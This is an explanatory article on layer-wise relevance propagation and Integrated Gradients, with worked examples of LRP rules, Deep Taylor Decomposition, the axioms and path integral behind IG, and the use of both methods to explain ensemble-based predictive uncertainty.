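# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, and their use in explaining model uncertainty

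## Explaining a prediction and explaining a doubt

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Integrated Gradients (IG) are methods for explaining the output of a neural network. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced IG in 2017. Each method divides the network's output for a single input among that input's features, such as the pixels of an image or the values in a row of a table. Neither uses random numbers, so repeating a run with the same network, input and settings gives the same result. Their inventors designed them to explain predictions, but researchers have more recently also used them to find which features make a network uncertain.

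### Attributing an output to features

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which passes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

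The gradient of the output contains one derivative per input feature, which measures how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant in a small region around most inputs and jumps where a neuron switches on or off.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, measuring how much each feature contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis and from explanation in general, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals ("the loan would have gone through with a higher income"). An attribution describes the model's arithmetic, and using it to infer what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature requires further assumptions.

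Suppose a linear model prices houses, in thousands of euros, at 2 × size − 1 × age + 50, with size in square metres and age in years. It prices a 30-year-old house of 120 square metres at 240 − 30 + 50 = 260. The natural attribution multiplies each feature's value by its weight, which gives 240 to size and −30 to age and leaves the bias of 50 unattributed. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* that LRP, IG and several other methods reduce to this product on a linear model without a bias if the reference point is zero.

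Attributions depend on what the features are compared with. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) compares them with their averages, so in a linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution is its weight times (value minus mean). If the average house has 100 square metres and is 40 years old, the average prediction is 210. This house's prediction is 50 higher, with +40 from size and +10 from age. Age's attribution is now positive because the house is 30 years old, newer than average, but it is equally correct that age lowers the prediction relative to a new house.

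Nonlinear models add a second difficulty. A ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so the whole output could be attributed to either feature. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the output's derivative with respect to that feature, assigns 1 to each, and the total of 2 is double the actual output. A real network contains thousands of such neurons, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide the output among the inputs in these cases.

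### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

An ordinary network predicts a price or a class without indicating how far to trust the prediction. A classifier's last layer usually turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading these probabilities as confidence. Far from the training data, a network can assign a class a probability of nearly 1 without justification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that misclassified two photographs while reporting certainties of 83 and 88 percent.

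One remedy is to train several networks and compare their predictions on the same input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained each network on the full dataset, with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. They recommended using five networks by default. They also tried resampling the data for each network, a standard way to make the networks differ, but this worsened performance.

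An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, but Monte Carlo dropout, the method of Gal and Ghahramani, produces an ensemble from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training and run the same input through the network many times, each time with different neurons missing. Monte Carlo DropConnect, developed in *DropConnect is effective in modeling uncertainty of Bayesian deep networks* (Mobiny, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), removes individual weights instead of whole neurons. Where 50 neurons feed 50 others, dropout makes 50 random choices per pass and DropConnect makes 2,500.

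Both teams justify their method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one setting of them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues thought it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share parameters, particularly where nobody has tuned the dropout rate to the data. The two readings lead to the same calculation. With M predictions y₁ to y_M and their mean ȳ, the predictive variance is

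s² = (1/M) Σ (y_m − ȳ)².

Say three networks price the house at 230, 260 and 290 thousand euros. The mean is 260, the deviations are −30, 0 and 30, and s² = (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The square root, about 24.5, is again in thousands of euros. For a classifier, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) computes the same quantity from the members' probabilities for the predicted class.

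*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives a principled reason to measure uncertainty by variance. It defines uncertainty as the loss one expects even after choosing the best available action. If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. A different loss leads to a different measure. If the action is to state a whole probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the measure is entropy. Variance therefore suits the prediction of numbers, such as prices, better than it suits some other tasks.

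### What kind of uncertainty this is

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generated the data, and more examples of the same sort do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data can reduce it. Both contribute to predictive uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about a particular prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

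The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. Two classes that overlap when a model is given one feature may separate cleanly when it is given two, so measuring another feature can remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the same point.

Researchers agree less on how to turn the words into formulas. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, describes a learner that has narrowed a parameter down to two values, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is as large as possible under one definition, because the two remaining beliefs disagree so strongly, but close to zero under another, because only two candidates are left. Predictive variance measures disagreement, as the first definition does. If the parameter is itself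 the prediction, the variance is 1/4 when the two values are equally likely, compared with 1/12 when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Bley and colleagues and Schiller and colleagues both call s² predictive uncertainty, but it measures only part of that uncertainty. In the ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend for regression, each network outputs a predicted value and an estimate of the noise around it. The total variance is the average of the noise estimates plus s², the variance of the predicted values. If each of the three networks above estimated a noise variance of 400, the total would be 1,000, of which s² would be 600. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested using s² alone on a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and found it inferior to learning the noise as well. Gal and Ghahramani likewise add a noise term to the spread of their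 dropout predictions.

An explanation of s² therefore shows only why the members of an ensemble differ. It can miss a feature that makes prices inherently noisy if every member has learned to average over that noise.

### Three questions

Given an uncertainty estimate, one can ask which features drove a prediction and which features make the model uncertain about it. Answering the first question does not answer the second. For example, suppose the three networks are linear versions of the house model. They all subtract 1 for each year of age, but they add 1.75, 2 and 2.25 for each square metre, so their predictions are 230, 260 and 290. Another three networks all add 2 per square metre but subtract 2, 1 and 0 for each year of age, and their predictions are also 230, 260 and 290. Both sets have the same mean, the same s² and the same average attributions, 240 to size and −30 to age. But the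 uncertainty comes entirely from size in the first set and entirely from age in the second. Reducing it would require different data in each case, and no explanation of the average prediction could show which data to collect.

An uncertainty attribution explains why a model is uncertain about a prediction. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) defines it as a mapping from an input with J features to J numbers, each quantifying how much uncertainty the corresponding feature contributes. The definition does not specify how the uncertainty is measured. The uncertainty scores in that work come from errors in reconstructing the input rather than from ensemble variance.

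A feature can cause doubt about a prediction without counting against it. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a house-price model that relies heavily on size. If the model is given a house far larger than any in its training data, size is both an important predictor of the price and a source of uncertainty about it.

The third question is how far to rely on the explanation. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, treat an explanation as a function of the input, the model and the explainer's settings, any of which may vary. They add random noise to the input or to the weights of the last layer, recompute the explanation many times, and measure its total variance relative to its size. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes the risk of confusing these questions, which is that a clear explanation can give users false confidence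 in a prediction about which the model is highly uncertain.

The second and third questions are harder to separate than they look. If the explanation changes from one ensemble member to the next, most researchers would call that uncertainty in the explanation. Bley and colleagues use the same variation to explain the uncertainty in the prediction. Schiller and colleagues accept that the two can coincide, but only if the explainer meets certain conditions.

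### Deterministic and stochastic explainers

Some explainers add variation of their own. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME generates random variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model with a small number of features to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they can change with a new random sample, though Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting.

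In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested whether LIME selects the same features each time it is run. They trained a random forest on artificial data with eight features, ran LIME 100 times on each of six inputs, and found that the top three features varied from run to run. On a model of criminal recidivism risk, however, LIME selected largely the same features across 50 runs per input, so the amount of variation depends on the model and the input.

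Shapley values come from game theory. To calculate them, one adds the features to the input in some order, notes how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs equal to 1, starting from zeros, the first feature added changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets one half on average and the total matches the output. Direct calculation needs on the order of 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024). That is 2,048 for a table with 11 columns and roughly 10²³⁶ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Practical versions therefore sample some of the orders or subsets at random.

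So the randomness comes from estimating the Shapley value, which is not itself random. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that sampling can even give the exact values when features interact at most in pairs, using a scheme with paired samples that needs only one random ordering.

LRP and IG add no sampling noise, but if Monte Carlo dropout supplies the ensemble, an uncertainty attribution will still vary between runs with any explainer, because dropout switches off neurons at random. A repeatable explanation can also be sensitive to small changes in the input. When Chiaburu and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits, the explanations from IG and other gradient-based methods varied by about the same amount however small the noise was. This effect disappeared when they removed ReLU from the network.

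### What is in dispute

LRP and IG can agree exactly on a linear model, but they generally differ on a deep network. LRP works backwards from the output, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it. IG accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, without using the layer structure. If two networks compute the same function with different internal structures, IG must explain them identically, but LRP can explain them differently. Proponents of the two methods disagree about whether this is a flaw in LRP or a sign that it uses information IG leaves out.

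Since s² is a function of the input, one can apply IG or LRP to it as to any other output. Bley and colleagues argue that this handles interactions between features badly, so they instead explain each ensemble member separately and take the covariance of the explanations. Schiller and colleagues add that the covariance approach is valid only if the explainer is linear in the prediction and its attributions add up to the prediction. They count LRP and IG as meeting these conditions, and LIME and sampled Shapley values as failing them. It is not obvious that this distinction should be drawn between deterministic and stochastic methods, since exact Shapley values are linear in the model and add up to its output minus a base value, and only the sampling makes them random.

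## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and the case for it

LRP starts with the score of one output neuron and passes it back through the network until all of it is divided among the input features. The share that a neuron or feature receives is its relevance. The method is based on the view that a good explanation follows the steps the network took and preserves the total score.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the method with explanation by gradients, which are not directly related to the size of the score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Some pixels of empty street have large gradients because drawing something like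 a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score, even though the empty street did not make the score high.

### A definition by constraints

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints and leave the exact formula open. The first constraint is that the relevances in every layer add up to the output:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i

Here k runs over the neurons of one layer, j over those of the layer below, and i over the input features. The second constraint is that relevance travels along the network's own connections. If R_{j←k} is the message that neuron k sends down to neuron j, then

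R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k} and Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k.

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and it passes on exactly that amount. If every neuron does this, total relevance is the same in every layer.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the output. The same paper gives a counterexample that divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute value of each feature's term. The house model from the previous section has terms of 240 for size and −30 for age, plus a bias of 50, for an output of 260. This scheme would give about 231 to size and 29 to age. The total is right, but age gets a positive share even though it lowered the price. Bach and colleagues prefer to give each feature its own term plus an equal part of the bias, which gives 265 to size and −5 to age.

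*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives even cruder examples that are also conservative, such as assigning the whole output to the first pixel of every image. Conservation therefore ensures that none of the output is lost, but not that it goes to the right features, which depends on the propagation rule. Bach and colleagues suggest the further condition that if two inputs both push a neuron up, the one that pushes harder should not get the smaller share.

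### The backward pass

An LRP run begins with an ordinary forward pass that stores every activation. One then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its pre-softmax score and the relevance of the other outputs to zero. One can also choose a class that the network did not predict, to see what counted for or against it. LRP then moves back through the network one layer at a time, computing the messages and adding them up at each neuron. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged, so they need no separate rule.

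The simplest propagation rule divides relevance in the proportions of the forward pass. Neuron j, with activation a_j, contributes z_jk = a_j·w_jk to neuron k, where w_jk is the weight between them. The total arriving at k is z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k, with b_k the bias. The rule now called LRP-0 is

R_{j←k} = (z_jk / z_k)·R_k.

A small network is enough to see how this rule and its rivals behave. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

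h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ + 2·h₂.

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output is 5. Of that output, 3 comes from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so their relevances are 3 and 2. The next step is to divide these relevances between x₁ and x₂.

h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so under LRP-0 it sends back 2 and 1. h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1, but its relevance is 2, so it sends back 4 and −2. The attribution is (6, −1), which adds up to 5.

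### What the other rules change

LRP-0 has a weakness that is already visible in h₂. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_k is small compared with them, and the messages become much larger than the relevance they divide. Contributions of 100 and −99 would turn a relevance of 1 into messages of 100 and −99. LRP-ε, also from the 2015 paper, adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k:

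R_{j←k} = z_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))·R_k.

Each message is multiplied by |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε), so neurons with a weak or contradictory input lose the largest share of their relevance. With ε = 1, h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance and h₂ only half. The attribution is (3.5, −0.25), which adds up to 3.25 because the stabiliser absorbs the other 1.75.

Biases absorb relevance too. Under LRP-0, neuron k passes R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k) to its inputs and the rest goes to the bias. If the bias is negative, the inputs receive more than R_k. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the previous section outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. LRP-0 assigns 1 to each input and −1 to the bias, so conservation holds only if the bias is included. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs, but the network doesn't determine how to divide it.

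The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Writing z⁺ for the positive part of a number and z⁻ for the negative part, its current form is

R_{j←k} = (α·z_jk⁺ / Σ_j z_jk⁺ − β·z_jk⁻ / Σ_j z_jk⁻)·R_k, with α − β = 1,

where the sums include the bias. The 2015 paper has a plus sign in front of β and requires α + β = 1. Its setting α = 2, β = −1 is therefore the same as α = 2, β = 1 in later papers, which write it LRP-α₂β₁. The two parameters fix the ratio of negative to positive relevance at each neuron, in this case one to two.

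With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. In the example, h₁ still passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, but h₂ passes its whole relevance of 2 to x₁, so the result is (4, 1). Setting α = 2 and β = 1 causes a problem at h₁, which has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive part. It would pass down 6 when its relevance is only 3, so software needs an exception for such neurons.

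LRP-γ is a compromise that keeps negative contributions but favours positive ones. It comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and replaces each weight w_jk by w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺:

R_{j←k} = a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺)·R_k.

The γ-rule is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0, and it approaches the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution to h₂ from 2 to 4 and leaves the negative one at −1, so h₂ sends back relevance of 8/3 and −2/3. The resulting attribution is (14/3, 1/3).

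The sign of x₂'s relevance depends on the rule, even though the network and input are the same. It is negative under LRP-0 and LRP-ε, positive under α = 1, β = 0, and positive under LRP-γ when γ is above 0.5. All of these rules except LRP-ε conserve the output exactly. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 5 to 6, which matches the −1 from LRP-0. The +1 under α = 1, β = 0 includes x₂'s positive effect on h₁ but not its negative effect on h₂.

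LRP-γ in this form assumes that activations are never negative. That is true after a ReLU but not of standardised tabular data, where a negative input and a positive weight make a negative contribution, which the rule would wrongly amplify. Bley and colleagues therefore use a generalised version, which looks at the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the weight:

R_{j←k} = (z_jk + γ·z_jk⁺) / Σ_j (z_jk + γ·z_jk⁺)·R_k if z_k > 0.

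If z_k < 0, the same formula holds with z_jk⁻ in place of z_jk⁺, and the sums again include the bias. This case matters for neurons whose activation function can output negative values. For the input (2, −1) and γ = 1, the generalised rule counts the contributions to h₁ as 4 and −1, and the simple rule counts them as 4 and −2.

### LRP-0 and Gradient × Input

In a ReLU network, using LRP-0 in every layer gives exactly the same result as Gradient × Input. To see this, write g_k for the derivative of the output with respect to the activation a_k, and suppose that R_k = a_k·g_k in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the derivative is 1. If neuron k is active, then a_k = z_k, so R_k/z_k = g_k and its message to neuron j is a_j·w_jk·g_k. If it is inactive, it has no relevance and sends nothing. Adding up the messages gives

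R_j = a_j·Σ_{active k} w_jk·g_k = a_j·g_j,

because the sum is the chain rule for the derivative with respect to a_j. The same step works in the next layer, and so on down to the inputs. In the example, both hidden neurons are active, so the output near (2, 1) is 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (6, −1) again.

The proof also covers networks with biases, provided that the biases' share of the relevance is not redistributed to the inputs. Gradient × Input gave a total of 2 for the single neuron with an output of 1 because that total excludes the bias's share of −1.

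This equality weakens part of the original argument for LRP. If LRP-0 is a gradient method, it cannot be less noisy than one. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge that LRP-0 becomes noisy in deep networks because the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, an effect known as gradient shattering. They reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network. Any advantage LRP has over Gradient × Input must therefore come from its other rules, which need their own justification.

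### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues acknowledged that their rules were heuristic and asked whether anyone could justify them analytically. Montavon and colleagues offered a justification the same year with a method called Deep Taylor Decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point. It takes the function's value there and adds a term for each input, which is the input's difference from its reference value times the derivative with respect to that input. If the function is zero at the reference point, these terms divide the output among the inputs, apart from an error due to curvature. For a building detector, a good reference point would be the input photograph with only the building blurred out.

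Suitable points around which to expand a whole network are hard to find. Montavon and colleagues trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. When they expanded the entire network around the nearest point with an output close to zero, much of the relevance disappeared.

Their solution is to expand each neuron separately. An active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs, so its expansion has no curvature error. Assume that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k·c_k. If ã is the reference point for that neuron, then

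R_{j←k} = (a_j − ã_j)·w_jk·c_k,

and choosing a rule amounts to choosing ã. For h₂ in the example, the activations below are (2, 1), the weights are 1 and −1, and c is 2. The rules then correspond to the following reference points:

| Rule | Reference point for h₂ | Messages from h₂ to x₁ and x₂ | Attribution of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 4, −2 | 6, −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2, −1 | 3.5, −0.25 |
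| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | 8/3, −2/3 | 14/3, 1/3 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| w² | (1.5, 1.5) | 1, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| zᴮ, inputs between 0 and 2 | (4/3, 4/3) | 4/3, 2/3 | 10/3, 5/3 |

LRP-0 compares the input with the origin, which is about 2.2 away. The reference point for LRP-γ is about 1.4 away, and the one for α = 1, β = 0 is exactly 1 away. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise of LRP-0 to the distance of its reference point, because a distant one brings factors into the explanation that have little to do with the input. The table also shows why LRP-ε loses relevance. At its reference point, h₂ is still 0.5, and 0.5 times c equals the relevance of 1 that is lost at h₂.

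The last two rows are rules for the first layer, where the inputs may be negative and the rules for hidden layers do not fit. The w²-rule takes the nearest point at which the neuron switches off, wherever that lies, and so divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The zᴮ-rule is for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. If l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values of input i, then

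R_{i←j} = (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_i (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻)·R_j.

This compares each input with the value in its range that would support the neuron least. For h₂, that value of x₂ is 2. The actual value is 1, which supports h₂ more, so x₂ receives positive relevance even though its weight is negative.

Montavon and colleagues prove that the w²-rule, the zᴮ-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 are conservative and never produce negative relevance in a network with one hidden layer whose biases are zero or negative. Trained networks also have positive biases, which Montavon and colleagues treat as extra neurons that receive a share of the relevance. The setting α = 2, β = 1 is popular but, according to Samek and colleagues, has no such derivation.

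The theory's weak point is that it treats c_k as constant. This is true at the top of the network, but further down c_k depends on the activations. The argument is that two nested sums over many neurons dilute this dependence, which is plausible for wide layers but less so for narrow ones. In the two-neuron network, with α = 1 and β = 0, the relevance of x₁ is 2 times its value at the input (2, 1) and 2.5 times its value at (4, 1). If x₁ were a hidden neuron with more layers below it, treating that factor as constant would be a rough approximation. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore gives a good reason to prefer some rules to others, but it doesn't prove that the resulting attribution is correct for a deep network.

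### Different rules at different depths

Most users combine several rules in one network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study of image classifiers that rely on accidental features of their training data, is typical. It uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and zᴮ at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a similar combination as best practice in 2020, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, according to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022).

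Samek and colleagues explain why different layers need different rules. The top layers combine a few high-level features, so it makes sense to separate the evidence for a class from the evidence against it there, and LRP-ε removes the weakest signals. The stack of convolutional layers below is strongly nonlinear, which makes it hard to determine whether a single pixel helped or hindered the prediction. Rules that favour positive contributions spread relevance over groups of pixels instead. Bley and colleagues make the same distinction by setting γ to 0.1 in the convolutional layers of their image networks and 0.01 in the dense layers.

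Some other layers need their own rules. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several activations, and LRP gives that activation all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Users merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations, into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

Relevance is harder to assign when a network multiplies two activations. The LSTM, a network for sequences, multiplies a signal by a gate that controls how much of it gets through. Three groups have proposed different rules for dividing the relevance between them. The first rule gives it all to the signal, the second divides it in proportion to the two activations, and the third splits it equally. Samek and colleagues report that the first rule was clearly the best on language data with standard LSTMs, but not with some customised ones.

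The best choice of rules and parameters varies with the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends LRP-ε with a small ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared single rules with combinations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the relevant objects are known. Samek and colleagues note that using α = 1, β = 0 in every layer beat the combination of rules in that comparison.

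They suggest that setting as a default for unfamiliar ReLU networks, and recommend tuning the rules when there is an objective measure of explanation quality. Without such a measure, little prevents a user from choosing the rules whose heatmap looks most convincing. LRP is deterministic with fixed rules, but two careful users may choose different rules and get relevance scores with opposite signs for the same input, as with x₂.

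### The first experiments

The 2015 experiments covered two kinds of image classifier. The first was the bag-of-words model, which counts small visual patterns and was then still a serious competitor to neural networks. For a model trained to tell polygons from circles, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned positive relevance to the polygons and slightly negative relevance to the circles, although the training data did not mark where the shapes were. On photographs, the heatmaps revealed some of the model's shortcuts. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, and wood and plaster with a fur-like texture counted as evidence for a cat.

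Bach and colleagues began their neural network experiments with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One network with three hidden layers classified 99.2 percent of the digits correctly. When its input was a 4, LRP gave strong positive relevance to the blank space at the top. The same space counted against the digit being a 9, which would have a line there.

They tested such heatmaps by pixel flipping, which later gave rise to the feature-flipping tests that researchers now use to evaluate explanations of uncertainty. Each pixel had a value between −1 and 1, and flipping reversed its sign. When they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, the score of the correct class fell quickly, and many 3s turned into 8s. When they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero, the score fell slowly. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects what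 the network uses. But the test included no other explanation method, so it does not show that LRP ranks pixels better than a gradient does.

Finally, they applied LRP without any retraining to a public network that recognises 1,000 kinds of objects. Relevance fell on the comb of a rooster and the fur of a cat, but also on the road under the cat, which had a similar texture. Strongly patterned wallpaper behind a lamp received little, so the method was not just detecting edges. A small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while a large one gave smoother and more positive heatmaps. In two images of toilet paper, where the network's score was low, the heatmaps were uninformative. They judged all of this by eye and wrote that, apart from pixel flipping, it was unclear how else to assess a heatmap.

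### The advantages its proponents claim

Speed is the least controversial advantage of LRP. Each explanation needs one forward and one backward pass, and Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. This speed matters a good deal for an ensemble because every member needs its own explanation.

The second claim is that LRP needs no baseline. Bach and colleagues stress that, unlike a Taylor expansion, it requires no point besides the input. This is true of the procedure, and it spares the user from deciding what a neutral image looks like. But Deep Taylor Decomposition shows that each rule amounts to choosing a reference point at every neuron, so the choice of rule partly replaces the choice of baseline. When applied at the input, all the hidden-layer rules above give zero relevance to a feature whose value is zero. In standardised data,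 that is a feature at its average, which can still matter to a prediction. Bley and colleagues avoided the problem in one study by replacing each input x with four numbers, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, at most one of which is zero for any x.

Proponents also claim that LRP is less noisy than raw gradients. The 2016 summary by Samek and colleagues reports that perturbing the regions LRP ranked highest lowered scores on ImageNet photographs faster than perturbing those ranked highest by squared gradients. But squared gradients are a weak baseline because they ignore the value of the input. The later chapter by Samek and colleagues compares LRP with Gradient × Input on a network that answers questions about pictures. For questions about the number of objects, LRP most often picked out "many", "how" and "what", while Gradient × Input picked out "things", "objects" and "the". The LRP heatmaps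 of the pictures also looked clearly better to the authors, though they could not say which method was superior for individual questions.

This claim has a plausible mechanism, since LRP-ε suppresses weak signals and LRP-γ dampens the cancellation that makes gradients erratic. But both rules do this by departing from the function's local behaviour, and a smoother heatmap is not necessarily more accurate. Researchers have since tested whether such heatmaps change when they randomise the network's weights.

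The trade-off, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge, is that LRP depends on the network's structure and needs access to every layer. It also takes more programming than computing a gradient, which deep-learning libraries do automatically. Because the PyTorch library had no complete LRP implementation at the time, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced Zennit, a PyTorch package that lets users assign LRP rules to layers. Two companion programs, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, group and display the attributions for a whole dataset.

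Zennit works with the layers the programmer defined. DynamicLRP works on the elementary operations that PyTorch-style libraries record to compute gradients, and *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents it as independent of the model's architecture. When an operation lacks the activations it needs to divide its relevance, DynamicLRP passes down a placeholder and fills it in once it has recovered those activations further down the graph.

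## How Integrated Gradients works and the case for it

LRP users must choose among rules that can give a feature's relevance opposite signs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) instead started with properties that an attribution should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them. The resulting method, Integrated Gradients (IG), requires only the network's gradients and a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents the absence of the features.

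### Why they started from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment for comparing attribution methods that would show whether a strange result came from altered data, a bad model or a bad attribution method. In tests such as pixel flipping, the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object. This penalises a method for reporting context that the network uses, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly.

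"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that axioms rule out faults in the attribution method. That seems too strong, because a method can satisfy a list of axioms and still divide the output badly among the input features. But a method that violates an axiom has a definite fault, whatever the model and the data.

The first axiom is Sensitivity (a). If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom, for example when f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the derivative at 2 is zero. Multiplying the derivative by the input still gives zero, even though x is the only feature and the output has changed by 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in trained classifiers,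 whose scores stop rising once the evidence is strong enough.

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP violates the second axiom, implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes. IG therefore uses gradients but collects them over a range of inputs, so that a flat region around one input cannot hide a feature's effect.

### The path integral

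IG moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example above, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

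That the numbers match is no accident. Write g(α) for the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the IG attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), so

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

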